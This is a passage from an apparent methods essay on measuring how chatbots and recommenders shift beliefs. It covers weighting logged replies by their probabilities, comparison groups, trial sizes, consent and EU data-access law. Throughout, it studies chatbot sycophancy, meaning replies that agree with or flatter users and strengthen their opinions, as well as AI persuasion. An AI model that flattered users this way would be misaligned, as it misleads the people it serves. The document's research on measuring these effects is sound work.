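If Ian sees the agreeing reply and repeats his opinion, his exchange counts as 1/0.8, or 1.25. If he sees the other reply and repeats his opinion, it counts as −1/0.2, or −5. If he doesn't repeat it, the exchange counts as 0. None of these numbers is the effect on Ian, but their average is. If he would repeat his opinion only after an agreeing reply, the true effect on him is 1. His exchange then has an 80% chance of counting as 1.25 and a 20% chance of counting as 0, which averages to 1. If he would repeat his opinion after either reply, the true effect is 0, and the average is 0.8 × 1.25 − 0.2 × 5, which is also 0.

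Dividing by P gives more weight to unlikely replies, because they also represent the times similar users saw the likely one. In a larger example, 1,000 of 2,000 users are insistent. Of these, 60% will repeat their opinion whatever the chatbot replies, compared with 30% of the others. Insistent users write in a way that makes the chatbot agree with them with probability 0.8, while for the others the probability is 0.2.

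| | Saw the agreeing reply | Saw the other reply |
|---|---|---|
| Insistent users | 480 of 800 repeat their opinion (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Other users | 60 of 200 (30%) | 240 of 800 (30%) |
| All users | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 360 of 1,000 (36%) |

In an ordinary log, agreement seems to make people 18 points more likely to repeat their opinion, although it has no effect on anyone. With the weights, the total is 480/0.8 + 60/0.2 = 900 for the agreeing replies and 120/0.2 + 240/0.8 = 900 for the others, so the difference is correctly zero.

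This method doesn't require a record of who was insistent. Insistence can affect which replies the system prepares and how likely each one is, but once those are fixed, chance alone decides which reply the user sees. Both replies were meant for the same person, so that person's lasting traits are the same whichever one appears. One way around Shalizi and Thomas's proof, described earlier, is to keep every input to a recommender. The method here is less demanding because the log needs only the probabilities that those inputs produced.

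The unseen reply can't influence the user, so if it predicts what the user does, the system must be matching replies to people.

### Finding the probabilities

Many recommenders already narrow millions of items to a few candidates before making a final choice, so they could log a rejected candidate with little extra work. For chatbots, Athey and colleagues suggest running the model a second time on the same message and dividing each reply's probability by the sum of the two. This gives the wrong weights if the second run is independent of the first. Suppose the model has an 80% chance of giving one reply and a 20% chance of giving another. The more likely reply comes first and the other second in 16% of cases (0.8 × 0.2), and the reverse order is equally common. So when the two runs differ, each reply is equally likely to be the one the user saw, and P should be 0.5 for both. The figures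 0.8 and 0.2 are right when the system prepares both replies and then picks one with those odds, as in Ian's case.

Instead of using the model's own probabilities, researchers can also run it many times on the saved message and count how many replies agree with the user. Athey and colleagues recommend continuing until the kind of reply the user saw has come up a set number of times, such as five, and then dividing the total number of runs by that number. On average, this gives exactly 1/P. If that kind of reply has a probability of 0.2, it would take about 25 runs to see it five times, giving a weight of about 5.

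The runs have to use the same model version and settings. This is easier for chatbots than for recommenders, because older chatbot versions often remain available, while recommenders may change too quickly to rerun. The results are easy to check, because where 80% of the runs agree with the user, about 80% of users should have seen an agreeing reply.

### Whose effect, and of what

The estimate is an average over users and over the pairs of replies that the system happened to prepare. Athey and colleagues call it a conditional treatment-averaged causal effect. It leaves out every exchange in which both replies agreed with the user or neither did. If a chatbot always agrees with its most suspicious users, the log contains no experiment on them, although they may be the people we worry about most. Very unlikely replies cause a milder problem. A reply with a probability of 0.01 gets a weight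 of 100, so a few such exchanges can dominate the estimate, and researchers usually have to drop them. The estimate also excludes people who never discuss politics with a chatbot.

Agreeing replies may also be warmer, longer or less factual than the others, and the estimate includes the effects of all these differences. That is useful to a company deciding whether to make its chatbot agree less, because the other features would probably change too. But researchers can't tell from it whether agreement alone strengthens opinions. They can better isolate the effect of agreement by keeping only pairs whose replies differ in agreement but match in other features, such as length, though they can match only on features they have measured.

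A more serious limit for studying persuasion is that logs record behavior, such as clicks, ratings and further messages, rather than beliefs. Ian may repeat his opinion because he believes it more strongly or because he is annoyed that the chatbot ignored it. The same method would work for beliefs if the chatbot asked some users for their opinion after a reply. But if replies that disagree with users make some of them leave before answering, self-selection would again affect the comparison.

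As with a single video in a feed, the effect of one reply differs from the effect of months of use. The method also compares the chatbot's replies only with each other, not with a newspaper, a friend or silence. If every reply the chatbot might give leans slightly to the left, researchers can't use its log to measure how that lean affects people, because the log contains no replies without it.

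## What a population-scale trial of AI influence would need

When logs contain no suitable comparison, researchers have to create one by giving some people a different chatbot, a different feed or neither. For the results to apply to a whole population, the trial also has to include people who wouldn't normally volunteer, last long enough for effects to fade or build up, and account for people outside the trial who react to the system.

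### Compared with what?

Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026) that the choice of comparison can change the sign of an effect as well as its size. In one of his examples, people discussed a real personal conflict with either a flattering chatbot or an unflattering one, and those who got the flattering one became more convinced that they were right. But in one of the experiments, the researchers told the unflattering chatbot to regard the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Few people would otherwise have discussed their conflict with such a critic. If they would have talked to a friend who took their side, the flattering chatbot may have made no difference, or even left them less sure that they were right.

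Tappin collects results for several other comparisons.

| What the comparison group gets | What studies have found |
|---|---|
| No information | Chatbot users had more accurate beliefs about crime rates and vaccine safety |
| A web search | No detectable difference in accuracy |
| Text written by experts | Mixed results, with chatbot users sometimes less accurate |
| A chat with an anonymous stranger | GPT-3 reduced loneliness by about as much |
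| A video ad, when the chatbot is trying to persuade | Mixed results on which persuades more |

Most of the studies of accuracy used versions of ChatGPT that are now old, so newer models may do better.

A made-up example shows how the sign of a chatbot's effect can depend on the comparison. After asking the chatbot about a false rumor, people put the chance that it is true at 40%. They would have said 50% without looking anything up, 35% after a web search and 55% after asking a friend. The chatbot therefore lowers belief in the rumor by 10 points compared with doing nothing and by 15 compared with asking a friend, but raises it by 5 compared with searching. If half of its users would otherwise have searched, 30% would have done nothing and 20% would have asked a friend, its average effect is 0.5 × 5 − 0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 15, or −3.5 points.

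A trial can capture the right mixture of what people do instead of using a chatbot, without researchers knowing the percentages, if people in the comparison group go without the chatbot and otherwise do as they like. Researchers should still record what they do instead, for instance with time-use diaries, because the mixture will differ in other countries and years. It also changes as chatbots spread, since people who ask a friend instead may soon get an answer that came from a chatbot.

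Recommenders have the same problem. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model of two million Netflix users to estimate how much the current recommender adds to viewing. People would watch an estimated 16% less if Netflix recommended titles at random, 12% less if it recommended whatever was popular, and 4% less if it went back to the kind of algorithm it used about ten years earlier.

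### Reach and persuasiveness

Most of the chatbot trials described earlier measured how much a conversation persuades the people who have it. The effect on a population also depends on how many people have such conversations. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that reach usually matters more than persuasiveness because it varies more. Some content reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. The trials comparing AI with human persuaders fit this argument, since AI was less than three times as persuasive as ordinary panel members.

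Tappin adds that most people aren't very interested in politics, so far fewer may be willing to discuss it with a chatbot for five or ten minutes than to sit through a 30-second ad.

We can put reach, persistence and displacement into one rough formula:

shift in the population's average = share reached × (lasting effect of the system − lasting effect of what it displaced)

The next table applies it to three invented cases, with effects in points on a 100-point scale. In each case, 15% of the immediate effect lasts, which is about the share that remained months after the conversations with AI persuaders.

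| | Share reached | Immediate effect | Lasting effect | Lasting effect of what it displaced | Population shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign chatbot that replaces an ad | 1% | 12 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.015 |
| Everyday assistant that replaces a neutral search | 40% | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Everyday assistant that replaces a slanted news site | 40% | 1 | 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.04 |

The assistant is a twelfth as persuasive as the campaign chatbot but moves the population four times as far. In the last row, the assistant leans the same way as the news site but is less persuasive, so the population ends up further from the view they both favor than it would without the assistant.

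The 15% is the least certain number because it comes from people who had a short series of conversations in an experiment, and someone who uses an assistant every day may keep renewing the effect. The formula also uses averages, so it gives the wrong result if the people a system reaches are unusually easy or hard to persuade.

A trial that pays every participant to chat with an AI for nine minutes fixes the share of people reached at 100%. To measure influence across a population, researchers should instead randomize whether people have access to the system, or how easy it is to access, and let them decide whether and how to use it.

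### What to randomize

| What researchers randomize | What the comparison estimates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Access for scattered individuals | The effect on a person of losing the system while almost everyone else keeps it | Effects that reach everyone through friends, news media and creators |
| Access for whole regions or communities | The total effect, including people's effects on each other | Effects that cross regional borders |
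| Encouragement, such as a free subscription | The effect on people who use the system because of the encouragement | People who would use it anyway, or never |
| The system's behavior, such as how often it agrees with users | The effect of that behavior on the system's users | The effect of using the system at all |

Withholding a chatbot from scattered individuals is hard because they can use a competitor's. If they do, the trial estimates the effect of one company's chatbot compared with another's. Only a regulator or several companies together could withhold all chatbots from a region, and few would want to. Trials that encourage people to use a chatbot, or that change how the chatbot behaves, are more realistic.

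A trial of a system's behavior can include millions of people. At Netflix, Zielnicki and colleagues randomly assigned users to eight groups of about a million each. For five weeks, each group saw more recommendations for one category of titles, such as unscripted shows, and fewer for some of the others. The changes were no larger than those in Netflix's routine experiments.

The researchers used this experiment to check their statistical model, whose predictions of how viewers would switch between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with what happened. They then used the model to examine why a typical person who gets a recommendation for a title is much more likely to watch it than an average user who doesn't. By the model's estimate, 51.3% of the difference comes from recipients already liking that kind of title more, 6.8% from the effect a recommendation would have on anyone, and 41.9% from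 Netflix picking people on whom a recommendation has an unusually large effect.

More than half of the difference therefore reflects the kind of prior similarity that makes exposure and belief correlate even without persuasion. That split is the model's estimate, though, and the experiment tested only some of the model's predictions. The experiment also measured what people watched rather than what they believed. A platform could run the same experiment with political content, but it would have to ask people what they believe.

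Researchers need less control over the system if they encourage people to use it. To study political beliefs, they could give a random half of a survey panel a year's subscription to a chatbot, with a short guide to using it for news. They would then calculate the effect as in the outage example. The subscription and guide must change beliefs only through use of the chatbot, so the guide should not contain political examples or praise AI.

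### When the system learns from the trial

Encouragement can have effects that its designers didn't plan. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. In the spring of 2022, the platform had celebrities record videos telling people to go to sleep. Its recommender gave these videos a slightly higher score between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The boost stopped for each user once one of the videos appeared.

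The researchers analyzed 100,000 users from each group. In the group with the boost, 18.48% saw at least one of the videos, compared with 2.26% in the other group. Among people who never used the app at night, the boost had no detectable effect on who saw the videos, as expected.

The campaign increased late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and the increase outlasted the campaign by several weeks. Luo and his coauthors attribute this to the recommender, which had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. When those users watched the sleep reminders, the recommender's estimates rose and it began to show them more celebrity videos.

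That effect is surprisingly large for at most one boosted video per person. The evidence for the explanation is less direct than the evidence for the effect, because the platform did not randomize whether the recommender learned from the campaign. But if the explanation is right, a short trial can permanently change the system it is testing. For example, a month of encouragement to read political news could alter someone's feed for the rest of the year. Researchers who saw a lasting change in that person's beliefs might attribute it to the month's articles, when the cause was eleven months of different recommendations.

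A small trial can also misjudge a change because the rest of the platform has not adapted to it. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe this problem from their work at Roblox, a gaming platform. Call the current recommender π₀ and the new one π₁. Let D(π) be the world that results once everyone has recommender π, including what creators make, what becomes popular and what data the recommender learns from. The effect of a full launch on an outcome Y is

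E[Y(π₁) in D(π₁)] − E[Y(π₀) in D(π₀)]

In a trial that gives the new recommender to a share ρ of users, both groups live in the same mixed world, D(ρ), so the trial estimates

E[Y(π₁) in D(ρ)] − E[Y(π₀) in D(ρ)]

The difference between the two is the bias. When ρ is small, the mixed world is nearly the same as the old one. Creators have no reason to change their videos for 1% of the audience, a video that only the new recommender favors can't become popular, and the new recommender learns mostly from data that the old recommender produced.

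At Roblox, trials of a new thumbnail format found no significant effect before launch, but analyses after launch found an improvement. Changes to the ranking algorithm also did better after launch than in trials. Zheng and Zhao give no figures for these cases, and something else may have changed between the trials and the launches, so the cases illustrate the problem but are weak evidence of its size.

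The same thing could happen with beliefs. In a hypothetical example, each percentage point of hostile political posts in people's feeds cools their feelings toward the other party by 0.2 points. Hostile posts make up 10% of the old feed, and the new feed halves whatever share people write. If everyone had the new feed, hostile posts would get less attention, so people would write 40% fewer of them. If only half of users had it, people would write 20% fewer.

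| | Hostile posts in the new feed | Hostile posts in the old feed | Gain in warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial with 1% of users | 5% | 10% | 1.0 points |
| Trial with half of users | 4% | 8% | 0.8 points |
| Everyone compared with no one | 3% | 10% | 1.4 points |

Zheng and Zhao recommend a stage in which half of users have the new system, expecting its results to be closer to those of a full launch. In this example, the larger trial's results are further from those of a full launch, because people with the old feed also benefit when others write fewer hostile posts. Researchers can detect this adaptation from the drop in hostile posts in the old feed, from 10% to 8%, so they should track what the comparison group sees at each stage.

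They also propose training each version only on data from its own users. This can be prohibitively expensive, and it doesn't help with creators, who write for both groups. Randomizing whole language communities would help more, if most creators write for only one community. A small trial can also overstate what a full launch would achieve, as it would if creators learned to disguise hostile posts from the new feed after the launch.

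### How many people

The number of people a trial needs depends mainly on the size of the effect it should be able to detect. The 2026 follow-up of AI persuaders found a lasting effect of 1.9 points, which is a reasonable target, though everyday use may well have a smaller one. Suppose that opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, and that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the effect with the usual 5% test. Each of two equal groups then needs

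n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 30² / 1.9²

or about 3,900 people. The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

This assumes that everyone in one group uses the system and nobody in the other does. If encouragement changes use for only 30% of people, the difference between the groups shrinks to 0.3 × 1.9, or 0.57 points. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the difference, to about 43,000 people per group. If researchers also assign people in clusters of 500, and opinions within a cluster have a correlation of 0.01, the formula for clusters in the section on Facebook multiplies the required sample by 1 + 499 × 0.01, or about 6. Each group then needs about 260,000 people in 520 clusters.

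Surveying participants before the trial reduces the required sample, because much of the variation in their final answers already existed then. If the correlation between answers before and after the trial is r, adjusting for the earlier answers multiplies the required sample by 1 − r². A correlation of 0.7 reduces the sample to 51% of its original size.

| Design | People per group | With a baseline survey |
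|---|---|---|
| Assignment completely determines use | 3,900 | 2,000 |
| Encouragement changes use for 30% | 43,000 | 22,000 |
| The same encouragement, by clusters of 500 | 260,000 | 133,000 |

All the inputs are illustrative. If the effect were half as large, every number would be four times as large.

The last figure assumes that the baseline survey explains differences between clusters only as well as it explains differences between people. It may do better, because an area's average opinion usually changes slowly. If the within-cluster correlation after adjustment were 0.002 instead of 0.01, about 44,000 people per group would be enough. Surveying more clusters, with fewer people in each, also helps. Even without a baseline survey, 50 people in each of 1,300 clusters would do as well as 500 people in each of 520, with a quarter as many interviews.

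A large platform could reach these numbers, but survey participation would limit what a trial could detect. With a million people in each group, like Netflix's, a trial could detect a difference of 0.12 points if everyone answered a survey. If only 1.3% agreed to take part, as with Meta's invitation in 2020, the smallest detectable difference would be about 1 point. Detecting the 0.06-point population shift caused by the everyday assistant in the earlier example would require 3.9 million survey answers per group. No realistic trial could detect a shift that small in a population's average, though a good one could rule out a shift of 1 or 2 points.

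### Measuring beliefs and recording changes

Researchers should ask participants the same questions about their beliefs before the trial, several times during it, and at least once some months after it ends, because much of an early effect may fade. In the later surveys, they should also ask whether participants still use the system, to distinguish an effect that lasts on its own from one that daily use sustains.

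The surveys should take place outside the platform so that they include people who stop using the chatbot. Suppose average support for a policy is 50 in both groups and the chatbot has no effect on anyone's opinion, but it annoys some of the policy's opponents and they leave. If they make up 5% of the treatment group and their average support is 30, the remaining 95% average about 51. The chatbot then seems to have raised support by a point, more than half of the 1.9 points the trial is designed to detect. An independent survey company can avoid much of this problem by paying people for every answer, whether or not they still use the chatbot.

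The system also has to stay the same, or researchers have to know how it changed, as the dispute over Meta's feed showed. Chatbot companies often replace their models. In a one-year trial, a company could keep a random group on the original version to separate the effect of a new model from the effect of longer use. The company should also publish the date and purpose of every change to the model, its instructions or its ranking.

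### Consent

People can consent to a trial without knowing which version they have, as they did in the trials comparing AI with debaters and canvassers, but it is harder to decide how much to tell them. Telling them that a chatbot may try to persuade them would probably weaken the effect, as the experiments with warnings suggest. Using a consent form with the words "you may get a different version of this service" and promising a full explanation afterwards would affect the results less, but an independent ethics board should decide whether that is enough.

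Nobody can get consent from everyone in a region. If a company is about to release a feature anyway, it could randomize the order in which regions get it and survey only people who agree. This would change only the timing of the release, but the company would still be experimenting on people who never agreed to take part, which was the complaint about Facebook's experiment on emotions.

European data protection law adds further limits. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) cover platforms that offer both a profiled and a non-profiled feed. Under the guidelines, platforms should present the two equally, avoid nudging users toward the profiled one and respect their choice. While someone uses the non-profiled feed, the platform should not keep collecting data to profile them. A platform that encouraged a random group to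 turn personalization on would probably go against this advice. It would also have little data on what a personalized feed would have shown the comparison group, which makes a survey before the trial more important.

### Access to data in Europe

Outside researchers have mostly depended on companies' goodwill for data. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives them some rights to data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe two kinds of access. Researchers who are independent of commercial interests can get data that is already public on the service. To get internal data, they must also belong to a research institution and show that their project concerns a "systemic risk", such as harm to elections or public health. They apply for this data through a national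 regulator, which has 80 working days to pass the request to the company or explain why it won't.

Researchers have been able to apply for internal data since late October 2025. In May 2026, a European Commission official said that researchers had filed almost 50 requests but had not yet obtained any data (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). In *If at first you don't succeed* (DSA Observatory, 2026), researchers describe applying for TikTok data on the day the application website opened. Almost four months later, they learned that they had failed five of seven conditions, including proof of their independence and data security.

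The law is only beginning to apply to chatbots. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). But many conversations with ChatGPT involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that ChatGPT has more European users than the 159.1 million who use its search function. They think the chat function might still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the decision more narrowly, as covering the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information but not its chat function. Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen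 auf*, calls the classification defensible but expects its consequences to depend on how the Commission applies it.

The narrow reading would leave out much of what a study of persuasion needs, since a chatbot can argue for a policy without searching the web. On either reading, Article 40 provides access to data, and the Commission's description of it mentions no right to make a company run an experiment. Researchers could ask for the results of experiments a company has already run, or for the reply probabilities that would let them analyse its logs as small experiments. The company couldn't automatically refuse for commercial reasons, though it could ask the regulator to change the request. A new trial would still need the company's agreement, or a design that doesn't require it, such as giving participants free subscriptions.

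The EU's AI Act could give companies and regulators a reason to want such trials. Tappin notes that Article 5(1)(a) prohibits manipulative or deceptive AI techniques that lead people to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. As far as he can tell, neither the Act nor its guidelines define "otherwise". It could mean no AI, a different version of the same AI, or whatever else the person would have consulted.

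A trial could measure the AI's influence on groups, but not on a particular person. Suppose 10% of people make a certain harmful decision without the AI and 15% make it with the AI. If the AI deterred nobody, a third of the people who made the decision with the AI would not have made it otherwise, but the trial's results wouldn't show which people these were.
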